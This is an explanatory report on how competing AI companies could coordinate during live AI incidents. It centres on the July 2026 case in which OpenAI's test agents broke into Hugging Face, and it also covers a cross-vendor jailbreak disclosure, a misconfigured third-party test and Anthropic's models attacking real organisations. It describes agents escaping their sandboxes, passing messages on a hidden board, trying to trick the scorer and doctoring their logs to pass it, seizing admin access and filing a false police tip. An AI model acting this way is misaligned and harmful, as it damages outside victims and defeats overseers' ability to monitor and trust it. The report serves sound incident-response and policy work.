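# How competing AI companies can coordinate within hours during a live AI incident

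## What counts as a live AI incident and what companies would need to coordinate

A live AI incident is a failure, misuse or compromise of an AI system that is still causing harm or could resume at any moment. The company that runs the system can usually do the most to stop the harm, but it may not have the most information. The damage can occur on another company's servers, and a rival's system can have the same weakness without the rival knowing it. Coordination means that the companies involved act together, or at least know what the others are doing, while a delay of hours still matters.

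Many of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly offer hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls. Customers reach them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer of a hosted model can monitor traffic, tighten safeguards or close an account. Other models have downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot shut it off. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) recounts how the company, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, used one such model, GLM 5.2, to investigate a break-in. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a multi-step task by itself.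 In the research environment described in OpenAI's technical report on the same break-in, those tools included a command line and a browser.

### Incidents that one company cannot handle alone

One company's AI agents can enter another company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure while trying to solve a cybersecurity test, so each company had only half of the record of the incident.

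A smaller incident that month involved models from two developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was running a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public view. The Institute counted 19 events in which models went out of bounds, two by OpenAI's model and the rest by the other developer's. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, and told OpenAI on 3 August. The six-day gap did not delay containment, because the Institute controlled the machines the agents were working on. An outside victim would not have had that control and would have needed the developer's help immediately.

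A single flaw can also affect several companies' models. The standard example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. On 25 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports of software flaws to the software's makers, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. It describes one jailbreak that worked against eight AI services and another that worked against seven, with almost the same wording each time. The Center had notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X, the company behind Grok, on 8 April.

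That pace did little damage, since the Center judged the jailbreaks to be low-severity on their own. In a live incident, the same timetable would have left X uninformed for 33 days after five of its rivals knew. The note also shows that companies can disagree about whether they share a problem. DeepSeek, the only one of the seven whose statement the Center printed, said this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture.

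Misuse can also spread across companies when one attacker uses several companies' models. Suppose a criminal group drafts its phishing emails with one developer's model and writes its malware with another's. Neither developer sees the whole operation, and either half may look innocent. Developers track attackers separately and publish what they find. Google does this in the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), and Anthropic does it in periodic reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their platforms. It also passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. Published reports help with later attacks but come too late for one already under way.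 In one of Anthropic's cases, the intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Theft of model weights would be harder still to contain. If intruders copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer could close the hole they came through but could not switch off the copy. Useful evidence might then turn up at other companies, such as a cloud provider that rents computers to the thieves or a rival whose model helped them break in. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had already used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI. If they had been criminals, the evidence might have been split between the two competitors.

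An incident can also start with a supplier that several companies share. Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking skills before release for several frontier developers. One of its scenarios asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's invented name matched a real internet domain, and that the test environment had unintended internet access. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A developer looking only at its own model would have had very little evidence of the problem, while Irregular could see different developers' models making the same mistake.

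Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but they went public one at a time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 7 August, while Google did not confirm its involvement until mid-September. By then, as Constantin reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), the press had been treating a fault at one supplier as a series of separate breakouts. Irregular maintains that it had fixed the fault before the first developer went public on 30 July. If so, the incident was no longer live, and the seven weeks between the first and last disclosures did more harm to public understanding than to safety. Readers who thought that four companies had each lost control of a model would have drawn different lessons than readers who knew that the cause was one misconfigured test.

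### Five things companies might do together

In any of these situations, companies might warn one another, compare evidence, revoke access, stop a system or inform the public. These actions vary considerably in urgency and legal risk. Some of that risk comes from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Of the things companies need to coordinate, a warning is the most urgent and needs the fewest facts. "Replace these credentials" is useful before anybody knows who stole them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that had surfaced in an internal investigation, and later concluded that the activity was probably connected with the break-in at Hugging Face. Early warnings are legally difficult because a company may be admitting in writing that its system has hurt someone before its lawyers know the facts.

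Comparing evidence takes longer, typically hours or days, because both sides have to find matching traces of the same activity. Security staff call these traces indicators, and they include hostnames, accounts and file hashes (short codes that identify files). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a simple match, in which the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. More detailed evidence is riskier to share. A full transcript of a model's actions may contain customers' private data or reveal how a developer's safeguards work, and a competitor might learn things from it unrelated to the incident. Irregular wants companies to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts in advance, which seems right, since few lawyers would approve a new framework during an attack.

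Revoking access means cancelling the passwords, tokens or accounts that an attacker or a runaway agent is using. An attacker can keep using a stolen credential until someone revokes it, so even a few hours' delay matters. One intruder in Anthropic's report took a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Companies routinely close accounts under their own terms of service, though a company may be liable to the customer if it makes a mistake. But if rivals agree to refuse the same customer, a court could treat the agreement as a group boycott.

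Stopping a system is the most disruptive response, because it can mean taking a product away from paying customers, or ending an expensive evaluation or training run, on evidence that may be thin. Even one company acting alone can get this decision wrong. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. A coordinated stop, in which two or more companies suspend a model, feature, evaluation or training run because of the same incident, also raises a serious legal problem. Competitors who jointly withdraw products are limiting supply, and antitrust law exists in large part to prevent agreements to do that. A shared supplier can sometimes avoid this problem. When Irregular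 disabled its faulty scenario, it ended the risk for every developer whose models ran in it, without any agreement between competitors.

Companies can often wait to inform the public until they know what happened, but not when users need to protect themselves. That is why Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised people to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Publishing early may tip off an attacker or expose a flaw that another company has yet to fix. It also makes lawsuits more likely, especially if the statement wrongly blames someone else. An embargo, in which companies agree not to publish before a common date, may protect users while engineers finish a repair, but regulators could reasonably ask whether it was protecting the companies.

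### Sharing, reporting and responding

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the FMF published a brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, as follows.

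| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
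| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety and security knowledge. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has occurred, most often because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering.

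The Forum argues for keeping them apart because companies share freely only while they trust that doing so will not bring a regulatory penalty, a competitive loss or a lawsuit. If joining an exchange could by itself trigger a duty to report, it argues, companies will share less. It therefore favors voluntary channels for near-misses and odd signals, and formal reports only for events that cross a clear threshold. It also warns against reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause, and against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond. These are sensible cautions, though they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting.

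The table's last column does not include competitors. It assigns incident response to "internal teams, affected parties", and the brief lists the outside helpers as lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector bodies. In slides presented two days later at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop, the Frontier Model Forum changed the direction of incident response from "depends on context" to two-way or many-way, but kept the same actors.

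A broad reading of "affected parties" could include a rival whose model has the same flaw, since that rival is affected or may soon be. The phrase doesn't easily cover a rival that only holds evidence, as Anthropic would have if the Hacktron researchers had been thieves. That rival's help would resemble information sharing in content and incident response in timing, and the Forum's scheme has no category for that combination.

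## How OpenAI and Hugging Face handled the July 2026 intrusion

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating an attack by somebody it could not identify. A few days later OpenAI began investigating odd behaviour by its own agents. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face with a fairly routine warning, and the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

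Most of the public record of OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check the key findings. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, but not how OpenAI responded in the following weeks. The timing of that response is therefore known largely from OpenAI's own account.

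The table shows what each company knew and did. Times are in UTC where OpenAI has given them, and an empty cell means there is no public record of what that company knew or did.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and let the test run | |
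| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident and find that agents have taken control of an internal server | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Unaware | Agents obtain internal data from a production server |
| 13 July | Unaware | The intrusion ends; staff detect it at some point this week |
| 16 July | | Publishes a disclosure, having contained the intrusion and told law enforcement; does not know whose agents they were |
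| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Hears from OpenAI |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff see no link to Hugging Face | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face | Replies that it has already replaced two of them, and reports two further matches |
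| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the models in stages | Publishes a technical timeline |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on isolated environments to contain the agents. Agents in many of OpenAI's training and testing runs got their software packages from the same internal service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. In May they began using this service to leave notes for one another. Late that month, an internal team noticed the notes, and also noticed agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.

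When on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the run continue, responders already knew that its agents were probing OpenAI's internal network and using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. ExploitGym runs are supposed to produce hostile-looking activity, which may be why this did not alarm them. But they had also found that agents were cooperating and moving around in ways OpenAI had not planned. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and it has since revised its response plan.

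Late on 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. The next day responders found that agents had administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The company resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuild.

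OpenAI interrupted the tests before the intrusion, but this achieved little because the people planning the repairs did not understand the problem. Responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. According to Axios, OpenAI cleared the board during the repairs. The leaders could still have been unaware of it if the messages disappeared when staff rebuilt the server, though OpenAI has not described it that way. The agents had a new board by the afternoon of 8 July.

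This was a failure to share information between teams at one company, where neither lawyers nor competitors were an obstacle. A hotline between OpenAI and Hugging Face would not have helped at this stage, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to call.

### The intrusion and Hugging Face's response

The first confirmed compromise of Hugging Face's production systems came early on Saturday, 11 July. An agent ran its first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07 that day. In under 13 hours, agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By the time the intrusion ended on Monday, 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

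About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had used the message board took part in the intrusion, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test. The outside reviewers told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

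Hugging Face could see none of this background. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without naming a day. It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious signal would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests, but does not prove, that the weekend had slowed the company down.

By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their remaining footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff had used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, after first trying hosted models that refused much of the work. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which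 model was behind it.

Hugging Face therefore contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. This is encouraging, because in many incidents the first victim won't know whom to ask for help. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the limited first notice had the right level of certainty for that stage. Hugging Face added a detailed timeline later in the month.

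The incident continued at OpenAI after the damage at Hugging Face was contained. OpenAI had not yet found what the agents had done to its own systems between 8 and 13 July, and the tests were still running. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model came across access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package server. The incident was still live at OpenAI when Hugging Face, having dealt with the intrusion on its side, published its account.

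### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data, which was a reasonable question from a customer. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have learned more by asking whether any of its systems appeared in Hugging Face's logs, but it had no particular reason to ask that until two days later.

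The alert on Sunday 19 July concerned unusual use of the package server's accounts. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and, as they worked backwards, found that agents in an earlier run had stored files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI preserved the files and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace the credentials.

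Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the July intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised there was only one incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

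The three matches differed in strength. Two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen password, and OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made a common incident possible. The hostname connected the activity at Hugging Face with OpenAI's network. The storage account was even more specific, since it had no obvious reason to appear in both investigations unless the same agents had used it. Together, the three matches are very hard to explain as coincidence, and a short email could contain them all.

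Hugging Face's records also did not depend on the agents' own account of events. The outside reviewers told Forlini that the agents had put considerable effort into altering the logs of their actions to get past the scorer. Those logs alone could have misled an investigator, whereas these records were on another company's systems.

It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the OpenAI hostname. If its staff had seen it by 17 July, asking OpenAI about it that day could have connected the two investigations. If they only recognised its importance after OpenAI called on 20 July, an earlier conversation might not have helped, because the hostname was one detail among thousands of events. The hostname alone would not have shown that OpenAI was responsible, since attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, as these agents did. Hugging Face could reasonably have taken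 OpenAI for another victim, but that would still have been a good reason to call.

### How long each step took

OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July, about nine days after the first compromise and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's timeline gives no hour for the identification, so the time since the first compromise could be anywhere from 8 days 19 hours to 9 days 19 hours.

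An answer on 16 July would have helped Hugging Face only a little, since it had already removed the agents. Hugging Face would have learned sooner that its data had gone to a runaway test and probably not to criminals, and OpenAI could have started checking what the agents had copied. OpenAI had more to gain, because stopping ExploitGym on 16 or 17 July would probably have prevented much of what happened to its own systems on the 19th.

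That day, responders began stopping the agents' runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took control of a machine outside their test environment and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. The response was slow against agents that needed less than 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's clusters, though not scandalously slow for a Sunday.

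The alert of 27 June, the server failure and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems all happened on Saturdays, and the server failed on the evening of a public holiday. Any process that depended on reaching a particular lawyer or executive during office hours would have been useless at most of the important moments.

OpenAI moved much faster once it found the credentials, contacting Hugging Face that day and going public the next. This brought the kind of legal trouble that companies fear from early disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. But Hugging Face had already involved the police by 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on the incident staying secret.

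OpenAI took until the end of the month to turn everything off. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and sharply cut back the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models chiefly responsible were shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version of a model from that family, which had been receiving little traffic. Although OpenAI controlled every copy and had its whole leadership's attention, it took nine days after learning what had happened to find them all. A promise by several companies to stop a model "immediately" would need to allow for this kind of delay.

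### Where the accounts disagree

The first detailed account of OpenAI's delay was the Reuters story *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published in late July, a month before OpenAI's technical report. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's report agrees with the story's main point, that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure.

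The intrusion's start date depends on which event is treated as the beginning. The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026) reports that Reuters' sources dated the agents' attempts to escape to about 9 July. Hugging Face also begins its reconstruction on 9 July, and counted about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI dates the agents' renewed internet access to just after midnight on 8 July. All three accounts place the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Counting from 8 July instead of 11 July would lengthen the delay before attribution from nine days to twelve.

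The interval is longer still if it includes earlier episodes. On 13 May, one of OpenAI's agents used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file. Counting from that first misuse of a token gives 68 days. On 26 May, agents used other exposed tokens to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence linking that activity to the July intrusion.

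Sources give three different dates for the companies' first contact. OpenAI says it asked a question as a customer on 17 July, while Willison lists the question under 16 July. Paganini (2026), summarising the Reuters story, writes that the companies did not speak about the breach until around 20 July. That date probably refers to their first conversation about OpenAI's involvement, in which case it may not conflict with the earlier dates.

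Reuters also reported that OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish why they had looked. The 19 July alert described in OpenAI's report explains the search, but not anything staff may have seen on the 18th. Reuters' source said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about its agents. Hugging Face's disclosure confirms that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but does not name the agency or give the exact date of the report. The FBI declined to comment.

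### Other organisations the agents reached

Hugging Face was the most seriously affected company, but the agents also used other people's accounts and systems. One was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The agents took control of it and used it as a base for the intrusion. Modal says that its platform remained secure. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face amended its published timeline to make clear that the weak point was the customer's application. Without that clarification, Modal's other customers might have thought their data was at risk.

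The Organization 1 account belonged to a user of that service whose credentials were in a public archive of leaked text. Agents used the account for storage from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the service beyond that account.

On 28 July OpenAI said that agents had found and used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, with read-only access to two of them. It did not name the services and said that it would notify their owners directly. The agents had begun using the Organization 1 account on 9 July, and OpenAI had identified that account by 20 July. The dates when the owners heard from OpenAI are not public. If the owner of the Organization 1 account was still waiting on 28 July, OpenAI had known about the compromise for more than a week without telling them. Responders working on the largest victim can easily overlook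 smaller ones, which are also the least likely to find the problem themselves.

### How long victims waited in other cases

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records of past cybersecurity tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, the supplier whose faulty exercise also affected other developers.

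Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after it found the incidents, and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation had gone roughly three to four months without being told. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Because Hugging Face had detected its own intruder, there were two investigations to compare in that case, whereas here there was only one, prompted by a competitor's press statement.

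Anthropic's chance to act within hours had come much earlier. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for live monitoring to catch it in progress. In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, which shows that an outsider can limit the damage quickly without knowing that an AI developer is involved.

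Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to identify the relevant records missed a set of them. While gathering material for METR's independent review in August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected, though notice of the January incident came at least six months late.

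Publishing quickly also made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After closer study it withdrew that judgement, concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real, and that one of them had behaved recklessly even when researchers made the risk of real harm clearer. In July it also reported access to a database containing several hundred rows of one company's data, and it later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had good reason to publish before it knew all this, since waiting would have left victims exposed for longer, but anyone who acts on a first warning should expect corrections.

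The UK AI Security Institute moved faster after the hacking exercise went wrong on 28 July. It publicly reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

That month, another of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little practical harm. If a detective had taken it seriously, police could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person, and only Anthropic had the records to show that the tip was false.

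## The channels and commitments that AI companies have now

When OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, it contacted the company directly. The Frontier Model Forum already ran an exchange for safety information, but Hugging Face is not a member. Even for members, it is unclear whether the exchange can carry an urgent warning on a weekend.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

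In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the job of setting up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. The first arrangement took about 20 months. On 28 March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement, open only to members at that stage. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

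The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and members may share details of suspected attackers and signs of their activity. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking, acting autonomously, and helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

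The July intrusion doesn't fit these categories well, because they mostly cover attacks by outsiders on models. OpenAI could have told other members that its agents were able to break into a company, since that is a capability of concern. But the evidence that connected the two investigations consisted of stolen credentials, a hostname and a storage account, and the Forum mentions indicators only in connection with attacks on models. A lawyer willing to read the categories broadly could probably include this evidence, but it would be better to settle that before an incident.

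The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive. The last column of the table is a judgement about speed and is not part of the agreement.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do | Could it help within hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and build up intelligence, such as indicators and profiles of attackers | Yes, by searching logs for the indicators |
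| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Yes, by adding an alert |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in its own systems | Yes, if it has the same flaw |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack | Sometimes; a new filter is quick, retraining a model is not |
| Incident response | Strengthen its response plans in advance | Only if the plan is ready before the incident |
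| Model evaluations | Improve safety and security tests | Rarely |
| Safe development of models | Change how it builds models, for example with artificial training data that fills a known safety gap | No |
| Safety research | Advance research and independent testing | No |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures | No |

Incident response should be the most useful of these in an emergency. The Forum defines it as strengthening plans "by identifying threat-specific procedures and countermeasures in advance". Under this definition, a member could use a rival's account of an attack to rewrite its plan for the next one, but the wording does not clearly cover using that account to contain an attack in progress. The Forum's general definition of incident response is much broader.

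This probably matters less than it seems to, because a company that receives a list of hostnames can search its logs for the purpose of threat detection, even if incident response doesn't allow it. The nine purposes all concern safety or security, presumably so that members can share information without revealing commercial secrets or breaking antitrust law. In a live incident, the problem would be that a cautious employee has to decide which purpose applies before acting.

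The Frontier Model Forum has reported twice on the results of its information-sharing agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published on 16 February 2026, says that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts about biology and hacking that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May it called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither report gives the number of warnings sent, the time they took to arrive, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The Forum has good reasons to keep examples confidential, but it could publish a median delivery time without revealing confidential details.

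Members have some practice in finding the right people at rival companies. Before they signed the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. But a company preparing a publication has time to find the right contact, and reaching someone about an attack that began an hour ago is considerably harder.

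### What is public about who answers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the March 2025 announcement and the two 2026 documents as the Forum's publications on the subject. None of them contains a response time, an emergency number or a duty roster. They also leave unclear whether anyone at the Forum or a member company has to read a message that arrives at night. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, examined the agreement in late 2025 and found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The six members may well keep a private list of names and mobile numbers. Such a list should stay private, but the members could say that it exists and how often they test it.

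More is known about staffing inside individual companies, mainly because the Institute asked them about it. OpenAI told the Institute that it had response leads, on-call rotations across several functions and rules for escalating a problem. It also said it could withdraw a model update worldwide, as it had done after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported a named incident commander, a duty roster covering all hours, at least one live drill in the past year and the ability to restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had 24-hour contacts with relevant government agencies.

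These are the companies' own descriptions. A duty roster only gets an alert to a person, who may not act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff answered the alert of 27 June 2026 but let the test run. Neither company's answer includes a commitment to take calls from competitors.

### Companies outside the Forum

Hugging Face is not an obvious candidate for membership in the Forum, a group of frontier developers. But in July it urgently needed to find out whose agent had attacked it, and the Forum's six members were natural companies to ask. A shared channel would have let Hugging Face send the suspicious hostname and storage account to all six at once, assuming its staff had spotted them, and each company could then have searched its own records.

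Even so, membership did not obviously help in July. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but it began checking its old tests because of OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. Either no warning came through the Forum or the warning had less effect than the announcement. A private message could have reached Anthropic at most a day earlier, since OpenAI had only identified its agents on 20 July. Anthropic took two days after the announcement to begin its search, so the lack of a faster channel made little difference in this case.

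xAI, SpaceX's AI division, is the most prominent American developer outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. A failure to share would matter most when several companies' models have the same flaw. In 2025, xAI was the last of seven companies to hear about two jailbreaks, and the Forum's channel would not have reached it sooner.

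Smaller developers are in a similar position, but they have fewer staff to cover nights and weekends and less access to governments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the US government was keeping its rules for frontier models secret. That week, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies had discussed regulation with officials at the White House. A small company's model can have the same flaw as a large company's, and an attacker who loses access to one may move to the other.

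Under 2023 rules described by the Future of Life Institute, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud must remove unlawful content, correct their models where necessary, and report incidents and misuse to their regulators. These rules mainly concern control of information and do not give American companies anyone to contact. Companies on both sides would also hesitate to send details of an unrepaired flaw to a competitor in a rival country. However, Hugging Face was able to use Z.ai's GLM 5.2 in its July investigation without the company's help.

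In February the Forum said it would pilot sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. Starting with those companies makes sense for jailbreaks, which developers have to fix, but it would bring in xAI well before Hugging Face or the cloud customers and storage users whose accounts the agents used.

### Other channels

AI companies could use several other routes, and others are under discussion. The table compares them with the Forum.

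| Channel | Who belongs | Who answers at night | What participants may say | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six frontier developers | Not public | Three kinds of information, for nine uses | Respect the permitted uses; sharing is voluntary |
| Company security contacts | Anyone can write | Depends on the company | Whatever the sender's lawyers accept | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires it |
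| Existing ISACs | Companies in one sector | Many have staff at all hours | Threat information, under confidentiality rules | Mostly follow those rules; sharing is usually voluntary |
| Proposed AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure companies, perhaps with AI developers | Unknown | Information about threats to AI security | Unknown |
| Open letter of August 2026 | About 130 signatories | Nobody; it is a statement | It sets up no exchange | Nothing binding |
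| Planned Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Unknown | Unsettled | Possibly report incidents under agreed standards |

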